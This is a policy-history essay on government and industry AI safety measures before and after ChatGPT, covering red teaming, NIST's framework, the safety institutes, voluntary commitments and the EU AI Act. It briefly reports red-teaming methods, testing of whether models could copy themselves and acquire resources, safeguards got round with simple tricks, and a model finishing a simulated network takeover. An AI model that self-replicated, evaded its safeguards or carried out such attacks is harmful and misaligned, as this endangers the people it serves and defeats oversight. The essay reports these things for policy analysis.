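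In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. Meanwhile, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found its text. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

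OpenAI's announcement also urged governments to consider monitoring the spread and effects of AI more systematically and measuring its progress. A leading developer had therefore delayed a release on safety grounds, let outsiders examine the model and suggested government monitoring more than four years before the White House commitments.

On 2 June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, published joint practices for deploying them. These included banning harmful uses and enforcing the ban, evaluating models thoroughly, documenting their known weaknesses and sharing lessons about misuse. Anthropic, Google's cloud business and Microsoft issued statements of support. Four of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 had thus publicly backed a voluntary code before ChatGPT appeared. That code covered harms such as fraud, spam and bias, but not weapons or loss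 of control.

Researchers had also begun to publish methods for red teaming language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one model to write test questions for another and an automatic classifier to flag offensive answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. In August 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, with a dataset of 38,961 attacks by people on the company's models. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while most other kinds showed no such trend. Both teams looked mainly for harmful or offensive text. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen also requires knowing which answers are correct and which of those a novice could not easily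 find elsewhere.

The closest precedent is the testing of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. More than 50 experts in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk eventually took part. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. It is less clear how much of the center's work took place before ChatGPT's release.

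Before ChatGPT's public release, OpenAI was therefore already arranging the kind of testing that the White House later requested. Officials could hardly have copied the arrangement before March 2023, when OpenAI first described it with the release of GPT-4.

### A government test that companies entered freely

NIST had been running voluntary tests of another kind of AI, face recognition software, since 2000. A developer sends in finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has not seen. NIST counts how often the software matches pictures of two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person, then publishes the results under the developer's name. Companies take part without any legal duty, partly because a good result helps them sell their products.

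These tests could reveal serious faults. In December 2019, NIST published the results of testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. In comparisons of two photographs, many algorithms produced false matches for Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white ones. But Amazon, whose face recognition service was among the most controversial, had not submitted it for testing.

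Well before 2022, the US government had an agency, NIST, that companies trusted with unreleased software, and a routine for testing that software in secret and publishing the scores. In its face recognition tests, NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, so it can mark every answer right or wrong. In 2021 nobody had a comparable answer key for testing whether a language model made a biological attack more likely.

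### What a government could have asked for in 2021

Suppose a president or prime minister had asked the leading developers in the autumn of 2021 to have their models tested before release. OpenAI had already invited governments to take an interest, and staff from several developers had signed the 2020 proposals for red teaming. Google, DeepMind and Microsoft were also training large models. Anthropic was only months old and had no product, and Inflection did not yet exist.

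The models were much weaker than those of 2023. None of the five models that the White House named in the scope of the voluntary commitments existed yet. The obvious candidates were GPT-3, which customers could use over the internet, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. DeepMind and Google also had unreleased large language models. None of these systems was likely to help much with a biological weapon or to escape human control.

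Some tests for dangerous abilities existed by 2021. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser, and three colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. Among survey respondents who read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by researchers, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. In July 2021, OpenAI researchers published an assessment of Codex's hazards. They judged that it did not yet make malicious software materially easier to write.

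An advocate of the lack-of-levers explanation can reply that such tests would have been a poor basis for an agreement. They covered a few dangers, and researchers had designed each one for a single study. If a model as weak as GPT-3 had passed a weapons test, ministers would have learned little about later models. The companies also had less reason to please governments in 2021, when they could have declined and lost nothing. By July 2023 they faced public alarm and talk in Congress of compulsory licences, and a voluntary commitment was plainly better for them than a law.

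A government's request might have produced both the tests and companies' willingness to run them, as one small episode suggests. A Swiss government laboratory invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (March 2022) reports that the company's researchers had never considered the question before. They designed their own test, reversing the part of their software that steered it away from toxic molecules. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of them.

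Requests also brought quick results in 2023. In May, the White House announced that several leading developers would open their models to public red teaming at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. More than 2,000 people took part that August. This speed makes it hard to argue that the preparations needed years, although the companies might not have moved as fast in 2021, before public attention changed their incentives.

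At least OpenAI, and perhaps two or three others, would probably have agreed to a request in 2021. The request would probably also have produced tests for disinformation and malicious code, but not a good test for help with biological weapons. Even so, starting with weak models would have let officials and companies make their mistakes while the stakes were low.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

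Companies may also respond to a request with a promise and do little else. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments, scoring all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight promises, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. That is only moderate agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

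The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, and had also signed last, only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

The results on testing are worse than these averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of red teaming in all the areas the commitment listed. They were also the only companies to score for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The study gives the average score for this as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. With 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds,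 the average cannot exceed 21 percent, so the lower figure must be correct.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks.

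After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less evidence of it on information sharing and public reporting, which broadly matches their own results.

Neither check shows whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly got the companies that needed the least persuading to state publicly what they already did. For the same reason, an agreement in 2021 would have been just as easy to make and might have changed just as little. Voluntary commitments were already available as an instrument, but their effect depends on what a government asks for and whether anyone checks that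 companies comply.

### The same instrument in 2026

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order but returned to voluntary testing within a year and a half, signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, interprets the order as a continuation of the 2023 approach, redirected towards cybersecurity and national security.

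The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and other press accounts describe the period as the 30 days before public release. If partners receive a model before the public does, officials could see it earlier than those accounts suggest. But 30 days is a maximum,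 so a developer could offer far less.

The order rules out using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had considered something stronger. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original plan was a 90-day window, and that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about competitiveness. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* adds that the abandoned version had more compulsory elements and that industry leaders lobbied against it. The administration already had a stricter design and chose a weaker one, so a lack of political will explains that choice better than a lack of policy instruments.

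The order mainly adds a threshold based on directly measured cyber ability instead of training compute. The Commerce Department already had agreements with several developers for voluntary government testing. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority".

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the arrangement works. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Representative Don Beyer objected in JURIST that companies could still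 release powerful models without meaningful review.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the July 2023 commitments, are not among them. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

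| | July 2023 commitments | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the models | Company staff and outside experts | Federal agencies | Company staff and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harm to society | Cyber attacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to systems |
| Who oversees the company's work | Nobody named | Not covered | A committee of its board |
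| Legal penalty for ignoring it | None | None | None |

The accord fills some gaps in the 2023 commitments. It gives auditors and board members a definite role, and deadlines soon followed. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor could therefore approve controls that another's would reject.

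MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway. Only Congress can impose such requirements, but none of the voluntary agreements depended on legal compulsion.

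### The four requirements for voluntary testing

- Legal power: a government needed almost none to ask for promises, in 2021 or in 2023.
- Written design: the 2020 proposals for red teaming were specific enough for a pledge, and the joint practices of June 2022 showed that companies could agree on a common text. The July 2023 commitments were themselves vague, so a more exact design can't have been a precondition.
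- Technical means: this was the weakest of the four. By the cutoff, researchers had workable ways to provoke harmful text and had run early tests for disinformation and malicious code. Testing for help with weapons or self-replication had barely begun, and even in November 2023 the British institute still had to build its evaluation process.
- Staff and money: companies pay for their own red teaming, so a promise costs a government little more than the time of the officials who negotiate it. NIST had staff who knew how to run voluntary tests of companies' software, but a government that wanted to examine language models itself would have had to hire people for the purpose.

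## How far the safety institutes were built on existing agencies

In November 2023 the United States placed its office for testing AI models inside NIST, which had worked on trustworthy AI for more than four years. The United Kingdom already had two government bodies for AI, but ministers started a new one to do the testing.

### NIST's work before ChatGPT

In February 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help keep the country's lead in AI, and NIST had to plan the government's part in writing technical standards. NIST submitted its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues, 2019), on 9 August. Elham Tabassi, the first-listed author, later led NIST's work on AI risk. The plan called for research on how to tell whether an AI system is trustworthy and for more partnerships with companies, according to NIST's *A Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing AI Technical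 Standards*.

Congress went further in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. *Standards for artificial intelligence* (U.S. Code, 2020), a section of that act, gave NIST two years to work with industry and others on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also allowed NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, on ways to audit them, and on benchmarks for "safety assurance". NIST could sign cooperative research agreements for this work. Congress had therefore authorised much of what the US AI Safety Institute would do nearly three years before it opened.

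The same section authorised $64 million for this work in the 2021 fiscal year, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million over five years. These amounts are only ceilings, and Congress decides in separate spending laws how much an agency gets. In August 2022 Congress also instructed NIST to promote "safe and trustworthy" AI, in another part of the U.S. Code (2022), again without guaranteeing any money.

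NIST borrowed the framework's structure from its own earlier guidance on cybersecurity and privacy. It compared the framework to that guidance in testimony to Congress in autumn 2022 (NIST, 2022).

### How catastrophic risk got into the framework

In July 2021 NIST asked the public what the framework should cover. Brown (2021) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. He urged NIST to deal with "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". He also wanted it to address alignment as systems became more powerful and general. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended.

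About four months later, on 13 December, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) repeated much of this almost word for word. It referred to "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", but dropped the word "existential" and the reference to general AI.

Almost a year before ChatGPT's release, a federal agency published a concept paper with a paragraph warning of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, in wording taken from an advocacy group. At least some officials had therefore heard of the problem, but they were technical staff, and the paper does not show that anyone senior had read the warning.

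The first full draft of the framework, in March 2022, mentioned events of low probability and high impact but dropped the idea of catastrophic risk, which the Future of Life Institute (2022) asked NIST to restore. The institute also complained that the draft had a gap on general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, that can do many tasks their developers never planned for. In its *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* (2022), OpenAI asked NIST to make alignment one of the framework's guiding principles, because alignment failures could become a substantial risk as systems grew more powerful.

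Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted detailed guidance on catastrophic AI risk for NIST because they assumed the agency might lack the resources to write it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) included a scale for rating the size of a potential harm, a list of factors that could make it catastrophic for society, and steps for identifying how people might misuse a system. The researchers kept each piece small and separable so that NIST could adopt any of them individually. They also recommended a separate supplement for the most advanced general-purpose models, but expected that to take longer.

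Outsiders thought NIST couldn't spare the people to write several pages on catastrophic risk, which is some of the clearest evidence that staff and money were short before ChatGPT. An agency that short of staff was very unlikely to open a laboratory for testing language models. Writing those pages would have taken only a few people, though, since four academics produced a draft within months of the concept paper.

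NIST published the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 18 August. The agency acknowledged that current methods for measuring AI risks were "inadequate", but it also added a sentence saying that when catastrophic risks are present, developers should stop developing and deploying the system until they have dealt with those risks. This was stronger than anything in the voluntary commitments that companies later gave the White House. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked NIST to keep the sentence, and pointed out that the agency's older security guidance already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". The response also noted that one passage called for a "deployed product" to be proven safe, which could suggest that testing might wait until after release. NIST corrected the wording in the final version.

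### What the framework requires and leaves open

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out in January 2023, within weeks of the two-year mark. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern: decide who in the organisation is responsible, and keep policies and procedures in place.
- Map: work out how people will use the system and what could go wrong.
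- Measure: analyse and track those risks, with numbers where possible.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and act on the decision.

NIST kept the sentence saying that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage the risks well enough. It also gave the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death, and recommended that organisations be able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly.

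Yet NIST's framework gave little guidance to a developer who feared that its next model could help someone make a pathogen. NIST did not set a level of danger that counts as catastrophic or supply a test for whether a model had reached it. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so where no other guidelines exist, each organisation decides how much risk is reasonable. NIST conceded that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that the framework might not yet be usable in some settings. Its list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI includes safety, security, privacy and fairness, but not alignment.

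In a paper revised in February 2023, Barrett and colleagues judged that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. That seems fair, since NIST had said that developers should stop in the worst cases but left them to decide when they had reached one.

### What the American institute inherited

The Biden administration did not need a new law to create the US AI Safety Institute, which it announced on 1 November 2023. The institute was legally part of NIST, and the 2021 statute already covered research on safety benchmarks. On 2 November, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and non-profits to join a consortium to support the institute. Members would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which the statute expressly mentions. Federal laboratories had used this type of contract since the 1980s.

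NIST said that the institute would also build on work already under way and support use of the framework, and in particular help organisations to evaluate AI systems. At a workshop that month, an official called the framework "our touchstone", according to the published remarks in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*.

NIST's practice of bringing outside organisations together may have been its most useful contribution. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations helped to write the framework over 18 months. The consortium had more than 280 members by June 2024, ranging from Amazon to a paediatric mental health company. NIST also published statements of support from three groups that specialise in severe risks: METR, which had begun as the Alignment Research Center's team for testing models; Apollo Research, which evaluates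 advanced models; and the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, one of the Berkeley authors who had drafted text for the framework.

There was less continuity in staff, and by mid-2024 the people who had written the framework mostly had different jobs from the people who were going to test frontier models. Tabassi became the institute's chief technology officer in February 2024, but within months she was NIST's chief AI adviser. Her slides in Tabassi (2024), *AI Innovation Lab*, describe the framework, the standards work and two new NIST evaluation programmes, while a separate presentation in the same file, by the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, describes the institute.

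### What it had to add

Kelly's first item was "a new government capability to directly test frontier models", starting with abilities that could threaten national security. NIST knew how to test face recognition software, but it had no team that could judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone attack a power grid. The institute needed at least four things that the framework's authors had not needed:

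- Tests for dangerous abilities, designed with people who understood weapons and hacking as well as language models.
- Access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024, ten months after the institute's launch.
- Staff with security clearances. Knowledge of what makes a biological or nuclear weapon work is often secret, and in November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, which have it.
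- Specialists whom AI companies also wanted. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $192,000 in 2024, well below what a leading laboratory would offer. Kelly nevertheless described a team with recruits from those laboratories and an office in San Francisco.

The institute had very little money for this. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the institute's fiscal year 2024 allocation at $10 million. That same year, NIST's whole budget fell by more than 10 percent while the agency was struggling to repair its buildings. NIST asked for another $47.7 million.

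Under the 2021 law, Congress could have provided up to $85 million for NIST's AI work in the 2024 fiscal year. The institute's $10 million was less than an eighth of that. A shortage of money did constrain the institute, but Congress could have provided more without passing a new authorization.

### Why British ministers started afresh

The UK set up two AI bodies in 2018. The Office for AI, a policy unit shared by two government departments, worked mainly on strategy and on getting businesses to use AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised ministers on matters such as bias in algorithms. In December 2021 it published a plan for a market in AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether AI systems are reliable and fair. It expected private firms to do most of the checking.

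Both bodies knew about severe risk. The British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021, which the Office for AI helped to write, said that ministers took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability and goals that differ from ours. *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, from CSER in Cambridge, cited the strategy to show that an allied government shared NIST's concern. The government had therefore acknowledged the risk in writing more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but had not hired anyone to test for it.

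Ministers modelled the Foundation Model Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which suggests they thought the older bodies lacked outside leadership and a direct line to the prime minister. The Vaccine Taskforce had brought in a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, who reported to the prime minister and could place large orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for AI companies to slow down, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023 and also reported to the prime minister. A new body could recruit quickly from industry and universities under its own name, which would have been harder for an advisory centre deep inside a department, even with the same £100 million.

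Hogarth says the technology department had only one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived. This is about the strongest British evidence for the lack-of-levers explanation. In 2021, two offices had "AI" or "data" in their remit, but almost nobody in either could have tested GPT-3 if a minister had wanted it done.

The older bodies lacked testers because nobody had asked them to test. They had written the strategies and advice that ministers wanted. Even the original £100 million was mainly for economic aims, not safety. In early 2024, after the new institute was set up, the Office for AI became part of the technology department and the ethics centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

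### How long it took to test a model

If capacity was the missing requirement, the time each country took to build it shows roughly how large the gap was.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Funding announced, 24 April 2023 | Institute announced, 1 November 2023 |
| First money | £100 million, initial sum for the taskforce | $10 million, for the 2024 fiscal year |
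| First published test results | May 2024, after 13 months | November 2024, after 12 and a half months |
| First pre-release test that a developer confirmed | June 2024, after 14 months | October 2024, after just under 12 months |

The British figures depend on the start date used. Counting from 2 November 2023, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the published results came after six and a half months and the pre-release test after seven and a half. British officials mentioned access to unreleased models in February 2024, so the first such test may have happened earlier.

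In May 2024 the British institute published test results for five unnamed large language models. Several answered difficult questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. They could solve simple hacking exercises but struggled with harder ones, and basic tricks got past the safeguards of all five. The following month Anthropic said the institute had tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release.

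The American institute's first published results, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of the same model. They came from a joint exercise with the British, who had been testing for longer, so the American figure makes the institute look better than it should. The institute also spent much of its first year waiting for a director, who came in February, for its money, which came in March, and for agreements with the two companies, which came at the end of August. Less than two months after the agreements, it had tested a model that was about to be released.

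With a budget and a politician's support, each government went from almost no testers to a published evaluation in about a year, so neither delay looks like the time needed for a scientific breakthrough.

Building an institute was not very expensive either. The British institute had around 30 technical staff by May 2024 and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Paying thirty people at the top of that range would cost £4.35 million a year, though computing, buildings and outside contractors would add a good deal. The American institute ran on $10 million. If NIST had received that sum in early 2021, under the law that had just passed, and had taken as long to build a team, the team would have been working by early 2022, in time to join OpenAI's outside testers of GPT-4.

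A team in 2021 would probably have needed longer. Fewer people had the skills then, and many of those who later joined the institutes learned them at AI companies in the meantime. Companies had less reason to cooperate, and the team might have spent its first year inventing tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Even if the work had taken twice as long, the team would have been ready by the beginning of 2023, before GPT-4's release in March.

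The institutes' history supports the explanation that governments lacked policy levers in a narrow sense, because neither government could have properly tested a frontier model at a week's notice in November 2022. It does much less to explain why neither had tried to build that capacity. The cost was tiny by either government's standards, and the officials who had written down the risk in 2021 worked in the agencies that could have asked for the money.

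### The two bodies by 2026

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, whose remit covers weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. The same month, the American institute seemed likely to close. Fortune (2025) cited reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and described the institute as "effectively done for".

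In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and made it the main point of contact between AI companies and the government on testing. The center still signs voluntary agreements with developers and still looks for dangers from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8 percent for the American models it was compared with.

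Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, puts the center's budget at $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two. This is about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. According to the post, Congress rejected cuts that would have gutted the center and gave NIST another $45 million for AI research and measurement. The risk framework also survived the change of government, although NIST is now revising it.

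British tests have become much more demanding since the simple hacking exercises of May 2024. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed many governments. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Building such a test requires staff who know how real attacks work, and the institute had barely begun to hire them two years earlier.

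### The four requirements for a safety institute

- Legal power: available in both countries on 30 November 2022. NIST could study AI safety and sign research agreements under the law of January 2021, and British ministers can create a unit inside a department without any statute. Neither institute had, or later got, the power to make a company hand over a model.
- Written design: partly there. NIST had a nearly finished framework with a sentence on catastrophic risk, and Berkeley researchers had drafted more. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed a small government monitoring team in 2021. No government had a plan for a laboratory that would test models before release.
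- Technical means: weak. NIST had long experience of measuring software, but in August 2022 it called existing ways of measuring AI risk inadequate. Both institutes had to develop or borrow most of their tests for dangerous abilities.
- Staff and money: the largest gap at the cutoff, and one that either government could have closed. Congress had authorised $77 million for NIST's AI work in the 2023 fiscal year, and the UK found £100 million within five months of ChatGPT's release. The specialists were harder to find than the money, but both governments had enough of them to publish a first evaluation about a year after they started.

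## Rules already being written in the European Union and China

By November 2022 the European Union and China were further along in writing binding AI rules than the United States or the United Kingdom. If governments neglected catastrophic risk because they lacked a policy instrument for it, the EU and China should have been among the first to address it.

### Why the first European draft left out general-purpose AI

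The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI systems such as GPT-3. *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline by the think tank Open Future, notes that the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI didn't mention such systems either.

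The omission followed from the law's design. The Commission based the AI Act on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. A manufacturer states what its product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for that purpose, keeps the documents and signs a declaration that it complies. National inspectors can then examine goods on the market. The Act applied this procedure mainly to a list of "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. The maker of a recruitment program can check it against the requirements for its intended purpose, but a language model that sorts applications, writes poems and explains chemistry has no single intended purpose to check it against.

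Before ChatGPT appeared, three of the governments that held the Council's rotating presidency each proposed a way round this problem:

- Slovenia, November 2021: general-purpose systems have no "intended purpose", so selling one triggers no duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the wording. Whoever put the system to a high-risk use would be responsible for it.
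- France, May 2022: the developer has duties if its system might serve a high-risk use. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) did this by reading "intended purpose" as "possible use". Developers would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documents for ten years and help the companies that built on their systems to comply. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt.
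- Czechia, September 2022: the same idea, but the Commission would first study how to adapt the requirements and then set them out in a separate act, within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

Lilian Edwards, a law professor writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out a weakness in the Slovenian text. It would place duties on companies that adapt someone else's model, but they could not carry out those duties because they can rarely see the training data or make the developer change anything.

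A software industry group and the US government objected to the French and Czech texts. The industry group, BSA, published a letter in September 2022 opposing the inclusion of general-purpose AI. According to Open Future, the US administration told the EU that making all developers of general-purpose AI manage these risks would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". A year later, the same administration ordered American developers to report their safety tests. This demand was narrower, but it was aimed at much the same companies.

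Member states' ambassadors unanimously backed the Czech text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. Ministers formally adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December, six days after the release, but ChatGPT had not influenced its content.

### What the Council's text would have covered

The Council of the EU's version of the AI Act for ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would have done little about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Its list of high-risk uses covered eight areas, and the Commission could add new uses only within those areas. One area was critical infrastructure, so some large accidents were in scope, but none of the areas covered weapons.

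Developers also had to deal only with the risks "most likely to occur", which left out unlikely disasters. The Council had deleted a separate step on foreseeable misuse from the Commission's proposal. It had also exempted all research and development, so a company that trained a dangerous model had no duties under the Act until it sold the model or put it into service.

One provision let inspectors act against any AI system that presented a risk, even if its use was not on the list. But this power applied mainly to systems already on the market, and by then a copy of a dangerous model might be somewhere inspectors could not reach it.

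### What lawmakers added after ChatGPT

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament changed its position the most. The draft report of its two lead committees in April 2022 had no amendments on general-purpose AI, but on 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a new article on "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

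Parliament's article gave developers duties that applied to the model itself, however it was later used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts. Their models would also need suitable levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", which in AI safety research means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

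Parliament and Council then had to combine two different designs. A presidency note of 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described possible compromises on foundation models but had no draft text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November included draft text, with light duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk". Under this text, a model would be presumed to have the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the number in the American order of the previous month. A second test would have covered models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

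Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) cut the threshold to 10²⁵ operations and dropped the automatic test for business users. It also made adversarial testing (red teaming) compulsory and extended the risk assessment duty to cover risks that arise during development. A new explanatory passage listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, offensive hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves.

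The drafters attributed this list to "international approaches", and it closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published on 30 October 2023. Kraus reports that Buchanan said the code was "built heavily upon" the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. Those commitments had already mentioned easier weapons development and self-replication, so the EU's wording on catastrophic risk seems to have come largely from them.

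Negotiators reached their deal on 8 December. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final text, describes the 10²⁵ threshold as higher than Parliament first wanted and lower than the Council's 10²⁶. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4, which was already on sale, was above the European threshold but below the American one.

The Act allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it. Developers of models classified this way, whether above or below the threshold, must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious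 incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Provision on general-purpose AI | In a draft by | Before or after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of general-purpose systems | November 2021 | Before |
| Technical documents, and help for companies that build on the system | May 2022 | Before |
| Risk management and cybersecurity, for possible high-risk uses | May 2022 | Before |
| Power for the Commission to adapt the requirements | September 2022 | Before |
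| Duties on the model itself, whatever its use | June 2023 | After |
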